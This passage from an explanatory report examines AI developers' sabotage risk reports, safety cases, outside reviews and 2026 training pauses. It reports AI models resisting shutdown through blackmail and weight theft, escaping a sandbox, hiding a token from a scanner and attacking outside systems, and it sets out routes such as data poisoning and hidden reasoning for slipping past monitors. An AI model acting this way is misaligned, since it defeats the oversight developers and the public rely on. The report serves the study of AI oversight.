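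OpenAI also says its monitors currently catch every attempt to get around its security, but warns that future models may find weaknesses it doesn't know about. OpenAI could check this claim in the attack exercise, because it knew which agents were attacking and could compare their activity with the alerts. The claim is much weaker for ordinary training runs, where nobody knows how many attempts the monitors missed.

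## How developers argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Monitors miss some misbehaviour and sandboxes have flaws, so a developer that keeps using a highly capable model accepts some risk. Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining why it accepts that risk. OpenAI has published guidelines for a related document, the safety case, and says it now uses safety cases internally.

The safety case is an older idea, borrowed from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic called its document a risk report instead because it described the existing level of risk and did not argue that Anthropic had reduced that risk to a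 level fixed in advance.

A safety case has failed if it can't show that a system is acceptably safe, and the developer shouldn't use that system. By contrast, a risk report can be good even when it describes a high risk, as long as the description is accurate. Somebody then has to decide what to do about the risk.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published its first risk report on 28 October 2025, as practice for a case that its policy would later require. The report mainly covers Claude Opus 4, but also the slightly later Opus 4.1. Anthropic (2025) had determined that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold for AI research, so the report's conclusion had no consequences under the policy yet. The definition of sabotage, quoted earlier, excludes everyday faults, such as flattery or code written only to pass a test, and harm in which people play the central role.

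Anthropic began with three general claims about the model:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next, although it might still do something clearly wrong in rare situations.

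In short, Opus 4 couldn't carry out an elaborate plan in secret, and it probably had no such plan.

#### The evidence on concealment

SHADE-Arena is a set of simulated working environments in which a model gets a harmless main task and a harmful side task, and must finish the side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic also asked the model to do machine-learning research badly on purpose. In general, either the sabotage was obvious often enough to catch or the work was adequate.

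In another test, the model had to misbehave rarely enough to slip past spot checks but often enough to do some damage. It did extremely badly in the conditions most like real work, where monitoring was intermittent, but was fairly competent when the monitored tasks were obviously different from the unmonitored ones. Anthropic warned that better prompting might have drawn out more skill in all these tests.

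METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mostly accepts the claim about concealment but finds a significant weakness in it. A model may not need elaborate reasoning to hide a bad goal, because training could teach it not to mention the goal. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would then find nothing. This is more plausible if training has discouraged the model from showing misaligned reasoning, and Anthropic's training put some pressure of this kind on Opus 4.

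Anthropic first told METR that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. It acknowledged internal miscommunication and changed its practice for newer models. A reader of the public text could hardly have discovered the mistake, which came to light because METR could ask follow-up questions.

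#### The evidence on goals

The claim about goals depends mainly on a pre-release alignment audit, which used well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model. Anthropic found no significant signs of coherent hidden goals. But in extreme simulated situations, Opus 4 sometimes tried to steal its own weights or to blackmail people who appeared to be about to shut it down. It nearly always described these actions openly. Anthropic reasoned that if the model were also making well-hidden attempts, testers would have seen some partly hidden ones, and they saw none.

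The model might also have behaved well because it recognised the tests. It showed clear written signs of recognising them in about 5% of the conversations that Anthropic's automated auditor produced, and its behaviour changed little in those cases.

METR thought Anthropic was overstating how much this ruled out, because Opus 4 might be able to recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic later found that Mythos Preview often considered whether it was being tested without writing that down, which makes METR's objection look stronger.

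#### Nine pathways and their safeguards

Anthropic then applied these claims to the nine sabotage pathways. For each pathway, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be. It also rated how much reassurance came from the model's apparent lack of bad goals and how much came from monitoring and related safeguards.

| Pathway | Misbehaviour required | Reassurance from goals | Reassurance from monitoring |
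|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread poor work on safety research | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoned training data for later models | Moderately frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaks that damage Anthropic | Rare, simple | Moderate | Weak |
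| Copying its weights out and operating independently | Rare, complex | Moderate | Strong |
| Persistent rogue deployment inside Anthropic | Moderately frequent, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Research sabotage at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |

Monitoring gets a strong rating in only one row of the table. The table also understates how much the argument relied on the model's limited ability. Anthropic listed lack of ability as a separate factor only where it would directly stop the model. More often, limited ability helped indirectly, because a simple monitor was good enough to catch a model that would be clumsy at sabotage.

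A monitor that catches only one act of sabotage in ten can still help when a plan takes many separate acts. A plan that needs 30 acts has about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of going completely unnoticed, compared with 90% for a plan that needs one. Anthropic thought that a handful of clear detections could lead it to withdraw or heavily modify the model. But the 4% figure assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of catching each act. If the model has learned never to write down its aim, the monitor could miss all 30 for the same reason.

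Leaks are hard to prevent because one simple act may be enough. Anthropic considered them the least well-mitigated pathway and the most likely to cause a significant incident, but also the furthest from a catastrophe. Months later, an early Mythos model publicly posted an employee's code-related material, apparently just to finish a task.

### Poisoned training data, from claim to doubt

Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 added little catastrophic risk through data poisoning, the pathway in which the model corrupts the data used to train its successors. The model would have had an opportunity to do this whenever Anthropic used it to write or edit training examples.

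Suppose the model wanted its successor to overlook security flaws whenever a certain phrase appeared in the code. It would have to plant enough examples to change the successor's behaviour, while keeping each one subtle and the total amount of suspicious data small. A single session can't produce enough data, so the model would have to pursue the same aim repeatedly in separate sessions. Anthropic therefore rated the model's lack of stable dangerous goals as a strong protection against this kind of sabotage. It had seen essentially no sign of a motive to make a later model both misaligned and deceptive.

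As a second protection, Anthropic ran automatic filters over much, but not all, of its training data, and staff regularly spot-checked the data by hand. The company expected to catch most attempts to insert very harmful examples, but acknowledged that this was "not sufficient to allow us to rule out these risks". It also counted better audits of future models as a weak protection, since a successor trained on poisoned data would have to pass them.

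METR agreed that the pathway contributed little risk, but found that Anthropic hadn't explained how it assessed the complexity of the sabotage required. That complexity depends on the company's precautions, and METR noted that current systems could conceivably carry out the sabotage if there were none. METR raised the same objection to the pathway for targeted sabotage of safety research.

The doubts about the alignment audit matter here too, because if Opus 4 had recognised the tests and behaved well for that reason, the strong protection would be much weaker and the company would be relying on partial filters and spot checks. METR thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Confidence in the model's goals therefore depended partly on those limits.

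### The conclusion and its expiry conditions

Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It gave no probability, because its staff didn't understand the pathways well enough to agree on one. It also warned that the risk could rise substantially if its safeguards, or its evidence about the model's abilities or alignment, became much weaker.

Anthropic listed circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusion. One is a newly fine-tuned model going into broad use, including inside the company, without a fresh audit. Another is a setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could meaningfully see what the model was doing. A third is a critical safety function in which models did nearly all the work and no expert routinely checked it. The conclusion would also be in doubt if a model halved Opus 4's failure rate on any of the sabotage tests and the improvement appeared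 genuine.

These conditions are among the report's best features, because readers can see from them what would change Anthropic's mind. The conditions also show how quickly such a report can go out of date. When the report appeared, Anthropic had already published system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it said the report covered neither model.

METR agreed overall that the risk was low. Its earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and three significant and nine minor ones remained after Anthropic's revisions. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's written answers, to check for misrepresentation. It had interviewed only one by the time it wrote the review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

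METR also assessed the redactions and considered them justified. They were small and covered matters such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. The only ones METR thought material to its assessment concerned how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for its predecessor, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Public readers therefore can't check part of the argument from continuity with earlier models, and METR couldn't directly verify the computing estimates either.

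### How the argument changed in 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report, in February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) again agreed the risk was very low but not negligible. In 2025, one of its main objections was about the earlier model's ability to hide its reasoning. This time, its main disagreement was over how likely the alignment assessment was to detect misalignment. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of some mild misaligned behaviour the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

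METR was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but a developer can't have it before releasing a model, and will never have it for a model kept internal. Public use is also weaker evidence about sabotage that depends on access to Anthropic's own systems.

METR reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March. Anthropic was expected to update the public text to resemble the March version, and METR promised another review if the final wording materially affected its opinion. METR published its reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how they differ, and recommends reading the February review because it assesses the report as METR first received it. Keeping both reviews public is good practice, because otherwise a company could fix weak passages and readers might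 never learn about them.

The redactions were again limited. METR (2026) received five passages that are missing from the public version. Anthropic justified such cuts on the same grounds as in the pilot, misuse risk and commercial sensitivity, and gave its technical employees access to the full text. METR also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

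#### From inability to alignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, begins its case on sabotage with reasons to expect a model to be well aligned, including experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and researchers' difficulty in producing models that are coherently or subtly misaligned. It then presents the alignment assessment. The pilot instead began with what Opus 4 couldn't do.

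The order of an argument is only a rough guide to how much each part matters, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. In the pilot, Anthropic already expected that models in the fairly near future might be able to subvert many of its assessments and safeguards. By the time it examined Mythos Preview, it found real improvement in covert side-tasks, which Opus 4 had been very bad at. An argument based on inability gets weaker as models improve, so Anthropic must have come to rely a good deal more on alignment and safeguards, though there is no published figure for how much more.

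Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings also rose, from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The ratings show the direction of the change, but its size is hard to know because the words would fit many pairs of numbers. If "very low" meant one chance in ten thousand and "low" meant one in a thousand, for example, the risk would have risen tenfold.

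Anthropic's August risk report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. In it, Anthropic revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so they can cover models that outsiders would otherwise not know about. This is a clear advantage over system cards, which companies usually publish when they release a model.

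#### The gaps Anthropic admits

In the pilot, Anthropic described most of its monitoring as preliminary or incomplete. Automatic monitoring covered most internal use of Claude Code, but only after the fact. The company had precautions against agents sending data to the open internet, such as asking users to approve unfamiliar commands, but didn't apply them consistently enough to rely on. Most technical employees, and agents working with their access, could collect a lot of sensitive information.

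In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier meant to help prevent chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. ai.rud.is describes the resulting change to that risk rating as retroactive, which suggests that an earlier assessment had overestimated the safeguard. A risk report could overestimate internal monitoring in the same way, because its accuracy depends on the company knowing which safeguards are working. When METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring in March, it found vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about.

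Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the periodic reports but changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He found the August report moderately reassuring on balance, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all. His view assumes that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* is dated 28 September 2026, when the company's frontier training was still paused after the network escape of 20 September. OpenAI argued that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called the safety-case standard an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear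 power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

The guidelines call for evidence about alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Before a run, for example, the team would use AI agents and manual review to look for flawed tasks that reward cheating. It would have its strongest models attack the sandbox, and would store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them. These requirements correspond closely to what went wrong in the Hugging Face incident.

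The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set levels of recognition that would block a training run. This would make test recognition, METR's main worry about Anthropic's alignment assessments, a reason to stop training. It would work only if OpenAI could measure recognition even when a model doesn't write it down.

OpenAI's new guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express points out. They could require a detailed case before OpenAI continues training a coding model, but no equivalent case before thousands of employees start using it. The Safeguards Reports and safety reviews described earlier partly make up for this. But most of the pathways in Anthropic's pilot involve a model doing real work inside the company, which OpenAI's guidelines don't cover.

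By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and said such requirements had slowed its releases. By the company's own account, then, safety cases are a safeguard in operation on the five-level scale. OpenAI has also engaged outside groups for assessments it described as "complementing our safety cases" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

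In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. His assessment seems fair. OpenAI has described a more demanding procedure than Anthropic's, but Anthropic has published far more of its actual reasoning.

OpenAI has since suggested extending a similar principle to the whole industry. InfoCom, a Greek trade publication, reported in December that OpenAI's leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of capability. For the first level, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They left open how to enforce this.

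### Who can reject the argument

OpenAI's guidelines are more specific about who can stop a run. According to 卜's Chinese-language report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissent report, looking for holes in the safety case and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

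Giving each reviewer a veto is a good idea because only one of them has to spot a fatal flaw to block approval. If three reviewers each independently had an even chance of spotting the flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time, but a majority would spot it only half the time. In practice, the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, so they probably miss some of the same flaws.

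卜 adds that the leader of a training run would be directly responsible for its safety case, and that OpenAI would count this in performance reviews. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee would be able to see the cases, and auditors would get enough access to check them. If someone found a new problem that might invalidate a case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI would immediately begin steps to pause every affected training run. The duties to publish that she describes concern investigations of serious incidents, so outsiders may never see the cases.

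A dissent report is useful only if employees feel free to dissent. Within days of publishing the guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

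Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI's is entirely accurate, a junior researcher asked to criticise a colleague's safety case that month may well have been more cautious.

Anthropic's main internal critic, the Alignment Stress-Testing Team, reviewed the pilot with access to all the redacted text. It endorsed the overall level of risk but raised doubts about some of the evidence. Neither this team nor METR could reject the pilot. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews but didn't accept every criticism, and they published without waiting for consensus.

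Since version 3.0, Anthropic has had written rules for how it prepares, redacts and obtains outside reviews of its risk reports. An unfavourable review can embarrass the company, and perhaps persuade it, but doesn't stop it from using a model. As described earlier, that decision belongs to senior executives, with roles for the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Google DeepMind has several internal bodies that could do this work. Under its framework, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), response plans go to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust & Compliance Council once a model reaches an alert threshold. Approving a plan is a real power, but with several possible councils it isn't obvious who would make the final decision.

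### Comparable documents from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

When Anthropic published its pilot, Bowman and colleagues weren't aware of any other frontier developer that had produced a complete case of this kind. Meta has since come closest among the other three companies, with the Safety & Preparedness Reports it began publishing for Muse Spark. These reports cover particular models, but to be comparable with Anthropic's, they would also have to explain how a model could sabotage Meta from inside and why the company's internal safeguards would prevent it.

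Google DeepMind has promised to review safety cases for some internal deployments, but it is unclear how much of those safety cases the public would see. Its published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are useful evidence for a safety case but leave out most of the argument.

xAI's framework is a general plan, so it can't show whether the risk from a particular model in use at xAI is acceptable. The nearest thing to an argument about one model is xAI's defence of Grok Code Fast 1, which rested on the model's limited abilities and expected use. Anthropic's pilot also began with the limits of its model, but went on to explain what would happen if the model tried to cause harm anyway.

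## Whether developers kept their commitments when doing so was costly

A written argument that the risk is acceptable matters most when rejecting it would delay a product or stop a training run. OpenAI and Anthropic faced several such choices in 2026. OpenAI released a model without safeguards that critics say its framework required, and Anthropic withdrew a pledge before having to act on it. But both companies also stopped valuable work though no written rule clearly required them to.

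### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing misalignment safeguards

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before a model rated High in cybersecurity goes into large-scale internal deployment. This rule first mattered on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but treated it as High because it had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests.

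OpenAI wrote a Safeguards Report on misuse by customers and published a summary, but it presented no equivalent report on misalignment. Its monitor for internal coding agents still reviewed activity only after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that this did not provide protection against harm "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its framework required. It argued that this also violated SB 53, a California law in force since January that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

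OpenAI answered that its framework was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every model with High cyber capability needed these safeguards. It wrote that it meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

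The distinction makes some sense, because a model that can break into a server but loses track of its plan after an hour would struggle with most of the sabotage pathways described earlier. But applying it depends heavily on measuring autonomy, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for that. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its own experts' judgement.

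Other evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI thought the model's performance in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage skill, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and found that it outperformed human experts. But the model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage attacks. Apollo also used short tasks, told the model to commit sabotage, and didn't test whether it could hide what it had done. The model may well have lacked the autonomy OpenAI had in mind, but nobody had shown this with much confidence.

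Critics also rejected OpenAI's reading of the rule. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion. Her article presents the Midas Project's side of the dispute, but she points to a real inconsistency in the system card. OpenAI begins the card by saying that it is activating the safeguards associated with High cyber capability, but much later concedes that its internal monitoring would not be adequate.

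By its own account, OpenAI did not have an adequate monitor for internal deployment when it released the model. It also published its narrower reading of the rule in that model's system card. The critics have the better argument about the text, because a condition that readers can't find in a published rule does little to bind the company. OpenAI could have revised the framework before releasing the model. Whether it broke the law is a separate question, and in February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

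Following the stricter reading would probably have meant limiting internal use of the model or building, in February, the kind of live monitoring that OpenAI built after July.

#### The same rule after the Hugging Face incident

The argument from autonomy became harder to make in July, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days. OpenAI had also rated GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, as High in cybersecurity. Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards now seemed to be required for large-scale internal deployment, and Johnston asked where those safeguards were. OpenAI could reply that the attack came from a test, not a deployment.

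Several experts went further and argued that the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Calvin thought it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model met this definition.

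Johnston agreed that a plain reading supported that conclusion, but noted that the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws the agents used may not have been severe enough to meet it. Meeting it might require, for example, a flaw that gives control over the core of an operating system.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the Critical standard. It said it was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report. It later gave its first Critical rating to Astra, a model it says took no part in the attack. The charge that OpenAI ignored its duty to halt is therefore plausible but unproven, and the vague definition makes it hard to prove.

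### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards for the next capability level in place in time. GovAI found that an exception to this commitment had widened over the years. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could also do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic put this exception in a footnote.

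Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, nineteen days after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The old policy started with strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did less. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, but for future ones it now starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

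A less prominent change matters more for internal agents. Anthropic no longer promises the affirmative case on misalignment that its old threshold for AI research would have required, though its risk reports may include some of the same analysis. Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached that threshold, so the requirement was close to applying when the company removed it.

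#### Anthropic's reasons

The argument about competition got most of the attention. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also had practical reasons. It had expected capability thresholds to produce clear moments at which companies and governments would agree to act, but the tests were too ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't establish that the risk was high, and by the time a longer laboratory study finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly. Some safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build.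 Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added a reason that applies to any framework of this kind. The old policy, in his words as quoted by Gallagher, created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But a company that has to stop work whenever it finds that a model is dangerous has a strong incentive not to find that. OpenAI had the same incentive when deciding which models were Critical.

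#### Objections to the change

Some critics think Anthropic broke a promise. In the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Another said that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in such claims, but said he had seen few specifics about who promised what. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member described the new system as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". That fits the critics' memory that people at the company saw the old policy as binding.

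GovAI's objections are more practical. It argues that if companies can't act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that would bind all of them. It says Anthropic could also have kept some promises that wouldn't put it far behind a competitor, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

But GovAI also thinks openly dropping the pledge was better than keeping it and using the exception later. The exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Mowshowitz similarly prefers an official break now to a silent one later, especially one just before a release.

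#### What happened under the old policy

Anthropic changed the rule before announcing that any model had triggered a pause, so this was not a violation, though the release of GPT-5.3-Codex may have been one. Because of the change, nobody can know whether Anthropic would have paused. GovAI had already thought a pause unlikely. Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

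The one partial test came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter package that includes classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company says it developed better classifiers because of the policy than it otherwise would have, which is good evidence that a written commitment can change what a company does. But Anthropic describes the costs as reasonable, so the episode doesn't show whether it would keep a commitment that meant losing its place at the frontier.

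Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that month. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been for theft by employees. It looks less minor for internal agents, because a capable agent with an employee's access is in much the same position as a sophisticated insider.

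### Google's Deep Think update

Google's framework commits the company to re-evaluating a model when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google's further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

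She may be right, but the timing doesn't prove it. If Google did the further tests before launch, it may have met its commitment to evaluate the model and failed only to tell anyone. The delay in publishing was just a week, but if the company's first answer was wrong, outsiders had been looking at test results for the wrong model.

### The work OpenAI stopped

These cases suggest that written commitments give way when they become expensive, but OpenAI also paused work several times in 2026.

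| Work that OpenAI paused | Duration | Did a written rule require it? | Conditions for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a long-horizon model | Not stated. OpenAI had restored access by July | Apparently not | New tests, more alignment training and a monitor that can pause sessions |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Not clearly | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
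| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Not clearly | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| Reinforcement learning and internal inference with frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Not clearly | An attack exercise, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

#### The long-horizon model

OpenAI built this model to work alone for very long periods, and used it to disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that some staff then received limited, monitored access. In one case, the model was told to post results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and published them on GitHub. In another, it split a login token in two so that a security scanner wouldn't detect it.

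OpenAI withdrew the model and used these failures to design new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to remember them. It then restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

OpenAI doesn't present the pause as a requirement of its framework. Access to the model was limited, so the rule on large-scale deployment probably didn't apply, and the framework requires a halt only at the Critical level. Management therefore seems to have paused by choice. This was probably one of the easier pauses to make, because few people were using the model.

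It also came too late to undo everything. The results on GitHub described a faster way to train a small language model, and other participants in a public contest copied the method before OpenAI removed the results. Six later record entries cite the method, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing. Limited access reduced the number of such incidents, but this one still gave away a research result.

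#### The August pause

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It stopped Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a two-week training pause and a hold on its largest planned run in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

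Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters that companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate the pace of development. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

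It is debatable whether the framework required any of this. In February, OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, so it treated the model as High. In August, when it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, it applied its strictest security measures but called the assessment preliminary, and it did not rate the model Critical until 1 September. A Critical rating would have required OpenAI to halt development.

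In the passage Nolan quotes, that duty to halt also lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could therefore resume work once it had written the standards, even if it hadn't finished putting them into practice. It had already defined stronger requirements by the time it rated Astra Critical, so the duty may never have stopped any work.

OpenAI went further than that wording. It kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until they had moved to the more secure environments, and it moved safety and alignment work first. This is better evidence of restraint than the rating, because the company held back work until the safeguards were running. But the evidence comes from OpenAI, and outsiders learned of the training pause only when the company chose to announce it.

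#### The September pause

OpenAI stopped work after a research model reached the internet on 20 September, and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it had resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models". So the pause also interrupted at least some of the company's own use of its best models, which could have been very expensive because its staff rely on them every day.

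This pause came closer than the others to being required by a written rule. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, and its framework requires safeguards during the development of Critical models. The escape showed that a safeguard around frontier training had failed, so OpenAI would have struggled to justify carrying on unchanged. But the framework doesn't say how long a pause must last or who decides when it can end.

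OpenAI set the conditions for ending the pause and also decided that it had met them. The conditions were the attack exercise described earlier and the repairs that followed. These are much better conditions than a fixed date, because the pause would presumably have continued if the exercise had found a problem that OpenAI couldn't fix.

Outsiders couldn't check any of this at the time. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

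#### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This also appears to have been a management decision, and it may have cost OpenAI revenue from customers.

Withholding a release protects customers and the public from a model, but it does little to prevent sabotage inside OpenAI unless the company also restricts its own staff's access to the model.

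### Anthropic's halts after dropping the pledge

Anthropic paused some of its work six months after it gave up its pledge to pause. It said in a 31 August post that it had halted external cyber evaluations and stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause followed the discovery that Claude had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

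Anthropic's policy didn't require it to stop. Since April, the policy has stated that the company may pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate, even when not required to. Anthropic says this was already true of version 3.0. Management therefore chose the halt and could also choose when to end it.

Anthropic's critics expected the company to be less willing to pause without the pledge. It did pause on this occasion, but it stopped only part of its work, and only for weeks. Neither company's pauses in 2026 tested the much harder case the old pledge was meant for, in which Anthropic would have had to stop developing its best models until the safeguards were ready, while competitors carried on.

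## What outsiders can check without working inside the company

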